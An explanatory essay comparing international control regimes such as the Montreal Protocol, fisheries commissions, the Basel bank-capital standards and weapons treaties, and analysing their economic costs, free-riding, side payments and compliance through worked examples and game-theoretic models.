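# International control of technologies whose restriction costs economic growth

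## The regimes compared and the terms they use

A control regime is the set of rules, institutions and practices by which several states jointly limit a good, an activity or a technology. Some regimes limit things that hardly matter to an economy, such as nerve gas, which nobody buys for an ordinary purpose. Other regimes limit things that make countries richer, such as refrigerator gases, tuna catches or the amount a bank can lend on a given sum of its shareholders' money. These limits immediately reduce the income of particular firms and workers. The benefit usually comes later, and much of it goes to people who gave up nothing, including some in countries that never joined the regime.

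Forgone growth is the output a country gives up by complying. A factory that has to replace its machinery bears the loss once. A fleet that accepts a smaller catch while a fish stock recovers bears it for some years, and a permanent cap may reduce a country's output a little every year. Weapons treaties rarely impose losses of this sort. A government that builds fewer battleships saves money but gives up security or standing. Diplomats have long experience of bargaining over weapons, but it is not obvious how much of it applies to technologies that also drive prosperity.

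### Regimes that reach into ordinary business

States adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989. It limits the production and consumption of substances that destroy the ozone layer, which filters out harmful ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere. There are nearly 100 of these substances, according to the UN Environment Programme's *The Montreal Protocol*. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in air conditioners, plastics and hair spray. The United States accounted for about a third of world CFC production and consumption, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). The Protocol now has 198 parties, which is every state eligible to join. Its first controls bound only developed countries, while developing countries had a grace period in which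 they could increase their use, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Developing countries qualify for this treatment as "Article 5 countries" if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person per year when the Protocol took effect there. The Ozone Secretariat, a small UN office, handles daily administration, and the parties meet every year.

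The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced CFCs in much cooling equipment. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 their consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. According to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), developed countries began cutting in 2019 and must cut by 85 per cent from their baselines by 2036. Most developing countries began in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut by 80 per cent. A smaller group, which includes India and the Gulf states, starts in 2028 and has until 2047 to cut by 85 per cent. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment by 18 November 2026. Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were among the 22 that had not.

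No single treaty governs fishing on the high seas. *Regional fisheries management organizations and advisory bodies* (Lobach, Petersson and colleagues, 2020) counts some 50 regional fisheries bodies, most of which only give advice. Those that can adopt binding measures are called "regional fisheries management organisations". Their members are the countries that fish in a region or for a particular group of species, and the European Union counts as one member. They set catch limits, limits on fishing effort (such as days at sea) and rules on gear (European Union, *Regional fisheries management organisations*, 2022). Each has its own founding agreement. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission dates from 1949, while its counterpart in the western and central Pacific began work only in 2004. Fish cross the boundary between the two commissions' areas, and both manage Pacific bluefin tuna,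 a heavily depleted species. They had to form a joint working group to design a rebuilding plan, which both then adopted, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the International Community Regulates Fisheries Across the Ocean* (2025).

The Basel standards limit how far banks can lend on borrowed money. A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and can absorb losses. The first Basel accord, of 1988, set minimum capital at 8 per cent of a bank's loans and other assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $8 million of capital could therefore hold $100 million of fully weighted loans. Under a 10 per cent rule, the same capital would support only $80 million, and the bank would have to raise more from shareholders or lend less. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets the standards, has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks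 or bank supervisors, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish supervisor KNF. The committee decides by consensus, and the Bank for International Settlements in Basel provides its secretariat.

The Basel standards do not rest on a treaty. Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Members commit to writing the standards into their own law by agreed dates and to having their implementation reviewed. Even so, *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* finds that countries widely implement the standards, including countries with no seat on the Committee.

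The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. According to NTI, an American security organisation, it obliges its parties to destroy all their chemical weapons and forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer any. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the regime and has 193 member states. OPCW (2025) reports that Israel has signed the Convention but not ratified it, and that North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have done neither. The CWC is a weapons treaty, but it also belongs with the economic regimes because many of the chemicals it covers are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks but can also be used to make mustard gas. The Convention's declarations and inspections therefore extend to commercial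 factories that have nothing to do with weapons.

### The weapons treaties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the nuclear-weapon states agree to pursue disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The treaty provides for peaceful nuclear energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards to prevent military diversion. The NPT therefore also affects a productive technology, but it leaves countries free to generate nuclear power and mainly restricts what they may do with nuclear material.

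The treaty is under strain. Its 2026 review conference, which closed on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* attributes the failure to the dispute over Iran's nuclear activities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament.

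The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and has nearly 190 member states. It has a small support unit in Geneva but no inspectorate. A working group of its parties is now considering measures on compliance and verification. Its mandate requires that any such measures avoid harming scientific research or economic development (reproduced in UNIDIR 2026). Procedural deadlock kept the group from adopting a substantive report in 2025, according to the Stockholm institute SIPRI. Its ninth session ended in August 2026 with another procedural report and a draft still under revision (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

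The remaining weapons agreements cap the quantity of weapons each member may hold. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. New START, one of the later nuclear agreements between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads from February 2018, and expired in February 2026. These treaties had few members and no large organisation to administer them, and each government relied mostly on its own monitoring of the others.

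### The basic concepts

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produces it. When a refrigerator leaks CFCs, the damage to the ozone layer raises the risk of skin cancer for people on other continents. Neither the maker nor the buyer pays for that, so the price of refrigerators is too low and people buy too many of them.

The ozone layer is also a public good, which means that nobody can keep others from enjoying it and that one person's use leaves no less for the next. Public goods encourage free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. Suppose, for example, that ten equal countries use a harmful gas. Giving it up costs a country $10 million and prevents $30 million of damage, spread evenly over all ten. A country that acts alone pays $10 million and gets back $3 million. If all ten act, each pays $10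 million and gets back $30 million, for a gain of $20 million. But a country that keeps using the gas while the other nine stop gets $27 million and pays nothing, so it gains $7 million more than it would by joining them.

A fish stock on the high seas is similar in that it is hard to keep anyone out, but the problem is worse because one boat can catch the fish another leaves in the water. A free-rider can therefore take part of what the others gave up, in addition to any share in the stock's recovery.

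Participation is joining an agreement, and compliance is doing what it requires after joining. The number of members is weak evidence of how much a regime restrains anyone, because violations occur in member states and some non-members follow the rules. Every eligible state participates in the Montreal Protocol, but in 2018 scientists reported rising emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned worldwide since 2010. According to the Stimson Center, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal production and use in China. In banking, countries outside the Basel Committee apply its standards without ever having promised to.

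Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party complies. Under the Montreal Protocol, it begins with the figures that governments report each year. Adding up these reports gives a bottom-up estimate of emissions, and atmospheric measurements give a top-down one. The two do not match for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making another refrigerant. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties discussed the discrepancy at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026 and encouraged one another to share observational data voluntarily. Such a mismatch can show that something is wrong with the reports, but it may not identify which governments submitted the faulty ones.

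A side payment is money, technology or another benefit that a state receives in return for joining or complying. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays for new equipment, training and administration in developing countries. At the same Kigali meeting, the parties agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent funds from earlier years. According to the Stimson Center, the prospect of such help led China, among others, to join. Access to civilian nuclear technology is a comparable benefit under the NPT, but the treaty's safeguards have to cover that same technology.

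### Three kinds of restraint

How hard an agreement is to reach and keep depends a good deal on what a country would gain by restraining itself if no other country did.

Some kinds of restraint soon benefit the country that practises them, whatever other countries do. A coastal state that lets an overfished stock recover gets larger catches a few years later, provided the stock lives wholly in its own waters. Stricter bank capital requirements are plausibly another example, since many of the taxpayers and depositors who suffer when a bank fails live in its home country. Governments may still need an international agreement, because rules that are good for a country can be bad for its banks, which will object that foreign competitors face looser rules. The Basel Committee accordingly includes a "level playing field" among internationally active banks in its aims. Such an agreement mostly helps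 governments do what already serves their countries, so light enforcement may be enough.

Other restraint benefits a country only if enough others join in. If one country's tuna fleet stays in port while its neighbours keep fishing, they catch the fish it would have caught. The Ozone Secretariat expects the Kigali schedule for HFCs to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, but no country could achieve more than a fraction of that alone. All the members can benefit, which gives them something to bargain over, and payments can bring in countries for which the costs are too high. If a few countries stay out, the benefits shrink but do not necessarily disappear.

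Restraint can also weaken a country's position against a rival. The value of a battleship fleet in 1922 depended on its size relative to other fleets, so any ratio that favoured Britain put Japan at a disadvantage. Both could still gain from a cap, by saving money and lowering the risk of war. But neither could ignore cheating by the other the way it might ignore leaking refrigerators in a small country. A single violator may make compliance dangerous for everyone else. Side payments are also less effective here, because it is hard to compensate a country for losing a war.

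The regimes do not fit neatly into these kinds, because the same rule can affect members differently. The benefits of limiting CFCs probably outweighed the costs sooner for rich countries with high rates of skin cancer than for India, where most households did not yet own a refrigerator. For a state with no nuclear-armed enemy, the restraint required by the NPT is worthwhile as long as its neighbours show it too. Iran is in a different position. In November 2026, after a US and Israeli attack earlier in the year, its members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

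Artificial intelligence has revived the question because governments expect it to bring faster growth and an advantage over rivals, and because its productive and dangerous uses rely on much the same chips and models. There is still disagreement about which kind of restraint a limit on AI would be, and for which countries.

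## What a restriction costs in output, and for how long

A restriction's cost in its first year is a poor guide to its cost over twenty years. Suppose a country produces $1 trillion of goods and services a year, and its output would grow by 3 per cent annually without the restriction.

A transition cost ends once firms have adjusted. If refitting factories takes 0.2 per cent of output for one year, the country loses $2 billion and output then returns to its previous path. A level effect leaves output permanently lower but growing at the same rate. A level effect of 0.2 per cent also costs $2 billion in the first year, but the loss recurs every year and grows with the economy, reaching about $3.6 billion a year after two decades.

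A growth effect is a fall in the growth rate itself. If growth in a $1 trillion economy drops from 3 per cent to 2, output is only about 1 per cent short after a year. After 20 years it is $1.49 trillion instead of $1.81 trillion, about 18 per cent less. If the restriction is then lifted and growth returns to 3 per cent, output stays about 18 per cent lower than it would have been, unless the economy grows faster than 3 per cent for a while.

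Restricting a technology most plausibly slows growth when that technology helps people invent other things, as many expect AI to do. CFCs were useful as refrigerants but did little to speed up invention.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to weigh costs against benefits when it put the Montreal Protocol into American law. It issued a draft study in December 1987 and the final version, *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the following August. At the time, the Protocol required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

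The EPA first projected that, without controls, CFC use would grow until 2050 and then level off, and the ozone layer would lose at least half its ozone by 2100. Among Americans born before 2075, the extra ultraviolet light would cause nearly 179 million skin cancers and about 3.7 million deaths. The EPA valued each avoided death at $3 million and added much smaller sums for medical treatment, cataracts, crops, fish, plastics and harbours.

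To estimate costs, engineers examined the products that contained CFCs or halons and worked out what it would take to recycle the chemicals, replace them or do without the product. The EPA did not count the higher prices that users would pay to CFC producers, because the producers would gain what the users lost. It also left out temporary layoffs and administrative costs, which it could not quantify.

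Most of the benefits were many decades away, so the result depended on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits. A benefit of $100 in fifty years counts as $37 today at 2 per cent, the rate the EPA chose, and as $5 at 6 per cent.

On these assumptions the Protocol would cost the United States between $21 billion and $40 billion through 2075, in 1985 dollars, depending on how quickly firms adapted. The benefits would be $3,575 billion. A freeze on CFCs alone would have secured 93 per cent of those benefits for $7 billion to $19 billion, a far greater benefit per dollar than the further cuts would bring.

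The benefit figure depends on a projection of chemical use and skin cancer over more than a century, and it would be too high if people had responded to a thinning ozone layer by staying out of the sun. But the conclusion holds despite large errors, because at a discount rate of 6 per cent the avoided cancer deaths alone were still worth about 12 times the costs.

US output in 1985 was a little over $4 trillion. Even the $40 billion estimate, which covered nearly ninety years, was less than 1 per cent of that. Almost all of the benefits were lives saved, which add little to GDP. The benefits that would raise GDP, such as larger harvests and less damage to harbours, came to $58 billion, more than the estimated costs. The Protocol may therefore have paid for itself even in narrow economic terms, although the EPA considered these figures much less certain than the ones for health.

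The agency also considered the United States making the same cuts alone. The costs would be the same, and the benefits to Americans would fall to $1,373 billion, still at least 34 times the costs. The United States would therefore gain from the cuts whatever other countries did. Participation by other countries would bring Americans a further $2,200 billion in benefits at no extra cost, which gave the United States a strong reason to want a treaty as well.

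These figures do not cover the policy that eventually took effect, because the parties later replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. Before the phase-out was complete, Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market advocacy group, forecast costs of $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for refrigeration and air conditioning alone, or $445 to $994 per household. That is well above the EPA's estimate for the weaker rules, but even the top of the range is about $10 billion a year, less than 0.2 per cent of US output at the time.

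The realised cost is harder to establish than either forecast, since nobody can observe what firms would have spent without the treaty. Market prices give a partial answer. When a quota makes CFCs scarce, their price rises until enough users find it cheaper to switch, so the increase roughly measures the cost of giving up the last kilogram. Most of the other kilograms were cheaper to give up, so multiplying the price increase by the whole reduction gives something closer to an upper limit than to the actual cost.

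### Forecast and actual costs

Evidence from other regulations gives some idea of how far to trust such forecasts. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared the forecast and actual direct costs of 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules. The forecasts were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

Harrington and colleagues found that many of the errors in cost forecasts came from misjudging how much pollution a rule would remove, so a forecast that was too high doesn't necessarily show that regulation was cheaper than people feared. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100 tonnes at $1,000 a tonne, and the rule removes only 60 tonnes at that price. The forecast of $100,000 was $40,000 too high, but the agency got the cost per tonne right and the public received 40 per cent less of the benefit.

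*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) adds the statistical objection that neither frequent overestimates nor an average ratio of forecast to actual cost above one proves that forecasters are biased. In an invented example, three rules in four cost $80 million, the fourth costs $160 million, and nobody can tell in advance which is which. A forecast of $100 million for each is correct on average, but it is too high three times out of four, and the average ratio is about 1.1.

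The evidence is also thin. More than twenty years after that first comparison, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) had studies of only 13 major EPA rules to draw on. When an industry forecasts alarming costs, a government has some reason to expect the actual costs to be lower, but no reliable way to estimate how much lower.

### Bank capital

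After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee proposed that banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. Two official studies in 2010 estimated what this would cost, one for the transition and the other for the long run.

The Macroeconomic Assessment Group's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010) estimated how the transition would affect GDP. Modellers from central banks and regulators in 15 countries ran 97 simulations. They assumed that banks would raise their capital ratios steadily over eight years, charging more for loans and lending less in the meantime. In the median simulation, each extra percentage point of capital left GDP 0.17 per cent below its previous path after almost nine years, including the effect of other countries tightening at the same time. GDP then partly recovered, to 0.10 per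 cent below that path after twelve years. For the whole package, the largest shortfall was 0.22 per cent, equivalent to 0.03 percentage points less growth a year until the low point.

Excluding the effects of other countries' tightening, the output loss per percentage point of capital was between 0.07 and 0.30 per cent in three-fifths of the simulations, but exceeded 0.50 per cent in several. The loss depended heavily on whether the central bank responded by cutting interest rates. In one set of models, the median loss was 0.18 per cent without rate cuts and 0.11 per cent with them.

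The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010) estimated that each extra percentage point in banks' capital ratio would raise the interest rate on loans by 0.13 percentage points, or $130 a year on a loan of $100,000. Firms and households would borrow and invest a little less, and output would be permanently 0.09 per cent lower, which is close to the transition study's final figure. The paper found an effect on the level of output but not on its growth rate, largely because it assumed that trend growth would not change.

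Extra bank capital can also save output by preventing crises. Countries have had a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years on average, so the probability in any one year is 4 to 5 per cent. The median estimate of the total loss from a crisis is about 60 per cent of a year's output if some of the damage is permanent, and about 20 per cent in studies that assume a full recovery. Reducing the yearly probability by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.6 or 0.2 per cent of output every year. An extra point of capital that costs 0.09 per cent of output covers its cost if it reduces the probability by 0.15 points on the higher loss estimate, or by 0.45 points on the lower one.

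The Basel Committee concluded that bank capital could rise considerably before the costs exceeded the benefits. That conclusion depends most on how far capital reduces the probability of a crisis, and the Committee was much less sure about this. The effect shrinks as banks become safer. In the Committee's models, raising capital from 7 to 8 per cent reduced the probability three times as much as raising it from 10 to 11 per cent.

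According to UICIFD's *Impact of requiring more bank capital* (2010), the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, expected the new rules to reduce GDP in the United States, the euro area and Japan by three percentage points by 2015. That is more than 13 times the official estimate of the largest shortfall. The Basel Committee's evaluation of its reforms (2022) found no considerable evidence that they had harmed lending or raised banks' capital costs. The Committee was judging its own work, and low interest rates for much of the period may have hidden some of the cost, but a loss as large as the banks predicted would have been hard to miss.

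The case for much higher capital questions the Committee's assumption that shareholders will still demand a return of nearly 15 per cent when their bank becomes safer. If they accept 10 per cent, loan rates rise by 0.07 percentage points instead of 0.13. The Committee acknowledged that, in the long run, taxes might be the only reason shareholders' money costs a bank more than borrowed money. Extra capital would then cost the economy very little, and the best capital ratio would be higher than the Committee's main estimates imply.

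In December 2025, however, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for Tier 1 capital, the kind best able to absorb losses, from 14 to about 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Its report, *The FPC's assessment of bank capital requirements*, put the underlying optimum at 11 per cent. On the official estimates from 2010, holding capital at 13 per cent rather than 11 lowers output by roughly 0.2 per cent in the long run. A single crisis costs at least a hundred times as much, although it may not come for decades.

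### Chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory may still make thiodiglycol for ink, so it loses little or no production. But its staff must spend time filing declarations and preparing for and escorting inspectors, and inspections may interrupt its work. These burdens recur, so they amount to a level effect, though probably a small one. If a plant with sales of $50 million a year spent $50,000 of that on compliance, for example, it would give up 0.1 per cent of its revenue.

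The cost of exposing trade secrets is harder to estimate. A leak may be unlikely, but one that gave a competitor a valuable process could cost a firm more than decades of paperwork. Only the firm knows what its secrets are worth, and it has an incentive to exaggerate their value when arguing for lighter inspections.

### Fisheries

Restraint can raise output in fishing. The standard explanation is the Gordon-Schaefer model, which combines biology from Milner Schaefer with economics from H. Scott Gordon, both published in 1954. In Schaefer's model, a stock of X tonnes of fish grows each year by rX(1 − X/K), where K is the largest stock the sea can feed and r is the growth rate of a very small stock with plenty of food. Growth is slow when the stock is small, because there are few fish to breed, and when it is close to K, because food is short. Growth is fastest when X is half of K.

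Suppose a fish stock has a maximum growth rate, r, of 0.5 a year and a carrying capacity, K, of 1,000,000 tonnes. If fleets have fished it down to 200,000 tonnes, it grows by 0.5 × 200,000 × (1 − 0.2), or 80,000 tonnes a year. The fleets can catch that much every year without changing the stock. If the stock recovers to 500,000 tonnes, the sustainable catch rises to 0.5 × 500,000 × (1 − 0.5), or 125,000 tonnes a year.

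The larger catch also takes less work, because the fish are easier to find. The fleets have to catch 40 per cent of the fish each year to land 80,000 tonnes from the small stock, but only 25 per cent to land 125,000 tonnes from the larger one. If effort is proportional to the share they catch, the larger catch needs five boats for every eight used before.

Gordon explained why the stock ends up small. As long as boats make a profit, more of them join, and each leaves fewer fish for the others. Entry stops when the average boat just covers its costs, including what its crew and capital could earn elsewhere. Suppose entry stops when the stock is 200,000 tonnes. Costs and profits at three stock sizes are then as follows, with money expressed as tonnes of fish at the market price.

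| Stock (tonnes) | Share caught each year | Yearly catch | Fishing costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 40% | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 25% | 125,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| 600,000 | 20% | 120,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

The most profitable fish stock is larger than the one that gives the biggest catch, because the savings on fuel, boats and labour are worth more than the last few thousand tonnes of fish.

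The World Bank's *The Sunken Billions Revisited* (2017) applied a variant of this model to all the world's marine fisheries, treating them as a single fishery. It estimated that they earned about $3 billion in 2012, including subsidies, and could have earned $86 billion at the most profitable stock size. The $83 billion difference is the income lost to overfishing each year. Of that sum, 52 per cent would come from lower fishing costs, 33 per cent from higher prices as valuable species recovered, and only 15 per cent from larger catches. Costs would fall because fewer people and boats would fish, so a country would get the full benefit only if those no longer needed found other productive work.

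The estimate relies on a single model of the world's oceans, which is crude, and it includes losses from bad management in countries' own waters as well as on the high seas. Asia accounted for about two-thirds of the loss, but the World Bank warned that the regional data were less reliable than the global total.

Stocks have not improved since. In 2023, 62.4 per cent of marine stocks were within biologically sustainable levels, according to JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre, which summarised figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reported that this is a new low. The previous figure was 64.5 per cent, but part of the fall reflects changes in the FAO's methods and the stocks it covers, according to Wyke's *Five takeaways from the FAO’s SOFIA Report 2026* (2026). Sustainable stocks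 supplied 72.6 per cent of the catch, so the big fisheries seem to be in better condition than the small ones. The total wild catch has stayed between 86 million and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, according to the FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026).

### Why fleets resist a profitable recovery

If recovery pays so well, one might expect fleets to ask for limits. In the worked example, a complete closure would raise the stock from 200,000 to 500,000 tonnes in about 2.8 years. The fleets would forgo about 220,000 tonnes of fish, then land 45,000 tonnes more each year than before. Counting only the fish, they would make up the lost catch about five years after reopening, and the closure would return roughly 17 per cent a year.

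A 17 per cent return would be excellent for a pension fund, but a boat owner who pays 20 per cent on an informal loan would do better to keep fishing and repay the debt, and a crew member with no savings cannot wait three years at any rate of return. Trawlers have few other uses and many fishing towns offer little other work, so the closure probably costs the country more than Gordon's model implies. The model puts that cost at almost nothing because it assumes that boats and crews that make no profit could earn as much elsewhere.

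Owners could in principle borrow against larger future catches, but banks will hesitate because the owners have no claim to those fish. If anyone may enter the fishery when it reopens, new boats will arrive and take much of the larger catch. The owners' government may also decide to reduce the fleet permanently. Going from eight boats to five makes the fishery richer, but it ruins three owners unless someone compensates them.

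Reducing fishing gradually makes the early loss smaller than stopping it altogether, but the total gain is smaller too. The World Bank estimated that, at a discount rate of 5 per cent, the world's fisheries would have a present value of $514 billion if fishing continued as in 2012, $1,196 billion if effort fell by 5 per cent a year for ten years, and $1,465 billion if fishing stopped until stocks had recovered. Under the gradual policy, the industry's total profits would fall slightly below their existing path, but only for the first two years. Effort would eventually have to fall by about 40 per cent, and the owners and crews who left would not share in the higher profits. Many of the world's fishers are among the poorest people in their countries and have little access to other work.

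## Why countries join an agreement that costs them money

A government can accept that everyone would be better off with fewer CFCs or fuller fish stocks and still prefer that other countries bear the cost. Nobody can force it to join an agreement, and it can usually leave after joining. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must do better by staying than by leaving. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines how much such agreements can achieve.

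### How large a voluntary group can be

A simple version of the theory has 100 identical countries. When a country restrains itself, it bears a cost of c, and every country, itself included, gains a benefit of 1. If c is below 1, each country restrains itself without any agreement. If c is above 100, restraint is not worth its cost even for the world as a whole. If c is between 1 and 100, every country gains if all restrain themselves, but each does better by not doing so, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Barrett (1999) counts tuna fishing, the ozone layer and climate change among the problems that resemble it.

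Suppose some countries form a group and do whatever is best for its members jointly. If a group of k members restrains itself, each member pays c and gets back k, so the group does this only if k is larger than c. If c is 3.5, three members would lose 0.5 each, and four would gain 0.5 each. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so they stop. The leaver then gets nothing instead of 0.5, so it does better to stay. A fifth country would get 1.5 (5 minus 3.5) by joining, but it gets 4 without paying if it stays out, so it does not join.

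A larger group would lose members. In a group of ten, each member gains 6.5, but a member that leaves gains 9, because the other nine still gain 5.5 each and will continue. They could threaten to stop if a member left, but they would each lose 5.5 by doing so, so the leaver has little reason to believe them. The stable group is the smallest one whose members gain from restraint, because it is the only one in which a single departure would leave the rest with nothing to gain by continuing.

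| | c = 3.5 | c = 59.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable group | 4 | 60 |
| Gain to each member | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain to each outsider | 4 | 60 |
| Total gain to all 100 countries | 386 | 2,430 |
| Total gain if all 100 restrained themselves | 9,650 | 4,050 |
| Share of the possible gain secured | 4% | 60% |

When c is 59.5, 60 countries join the agreement and secure most of the possible gain from cooperation. But that gain is much smaller, because restraint costs more than half of its benefit to the world. In the case where full cooperation would bring the largest gain, only four countries join. In both cases, members gain almost nothing compared with outsiders.

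In this version each country restrains itself fully or not at all. Barrett's 1994 models also let countries restrain themselves partially, and they produce a large membership for a different reason. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) summarises the argument that many countries sign only if cutting pollution is cheap relative to its benefits, in which case they would have made most of the cuts anyway. In both versions, a large membership goes with a small gain from cooperation.

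### Unequal countries and repeated dealings

These results assume that countries are identical and that nobody pays others to join or penalises outsiders. They change a good deal if countries differ. Suppose ten of the hundred countries gain 5 from each country's restraint while the rest gain 1, with c still at 3.5. The ten will restrain themselves with or without an agreement. If they sign a treaty promising to do so, they will comply perfectly, but the treaty will not change what they do.

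Any of the other ninety would lose 2.5 by restraining itself alone. But its restraint is worth 5 to each of the ten, so even one of them could cover the loss and still come out ahead. Each of the ten would rather another paid, so they still have a free-rider problem, but there are far fewer countries to organise. For ozone, the United States was in much the same position as the ten. Sunstein (2019) notes that acting alone was worthwhile for it and for some other countries, which is consistent with the EPA's cost-benefit study.

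Countries also deal with one another year after year, so they can punish a cheat later. If all 100 restrain themselves, at a cost of 3.5 each, every country gains a net 96.5 a year. A country that cheats saves 3.5 but loses the 1 it received from its own restraint, so it ends up 2.5 better off that year. If everyone else then stopped for good, the cheat would lose 96.5 in every later year, and hardly any government would take that risk. But the other 99 could still gain 95.5 each by carrying on without the cheat, so they would be tempted to forgive it.

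Barrett's second model therefore allows only "renegotiation-proof" punishments, which the remaining members would not prefer to call off. When many countries share the resource, this model also implies that agreements do little better than countries acting separately. A treaty with many members and deep cuts seems to need payments, or penalties on outsiders. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance.

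### What high compliance shows

Countries that join an agreement seem to keep it most of the time. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that this is to be expected. Governments spend years shaping a treaty to suit their interests before they sign it. Afterwards, officials follow the rules by default because they do not have time to reassess whether each one is worth following, and most of them think legal commitments ought to be kept.

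On this view, few breaches are deliberate. Some happen because a treaty is vague. The world trade rules of the time banned import quotas, so American lawyers arranged for Japanese steel firms to limit their own exports "voluntarily", and it was unclear whether that broke the rules. Other breaches happen because governments need time to adjust or lack the means to comply. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent it has to regulate power stations and cars, which takes laws, engineers and money. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC consumption as required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help.

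Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which the United States had to decide whether to honour an inconvenient commitment. They admit that nobody can measure compliance in general. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score that record. They treat states' tendency to comply as a working assumption, useful to people who want treaties to work better.

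Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but whale numbers still crashed because the quotas were too high. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that compliance is often high because most treaties require little of their members. It compares treaties to school orchestras that rehearse less but make no more mistakes, because they have switched from Mahler to Haydn. Counting the mistakes doesn't show the value of rehearsals unless one also knows how hard the music was.

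For treaties, difficulty corresponds to depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues show why depth matters with an example of two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and agree to lower it. The deeper the agreed cut, the more each side gains if both keep to it, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. In their model, threatening to suspend the agreement for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Threatening permanent suspension can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent, and no threat of suspension can sustain a deeper one. These figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the pattern holds whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains from cooperation.

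The evidence includes agreements on arms control and trade. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none. The second would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Members of the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used formal sanctions only once. When they agreed on much deeper liberalisation in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

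In eleven fisheries commissions with weak enforcement, compliance was poor even among rich countries that could have afforded to monitor their fleets. Governments saw little point in making their own fishermen obey rules that others would ignore. Vague wording and lack of means don't easily explain the poor compliance.

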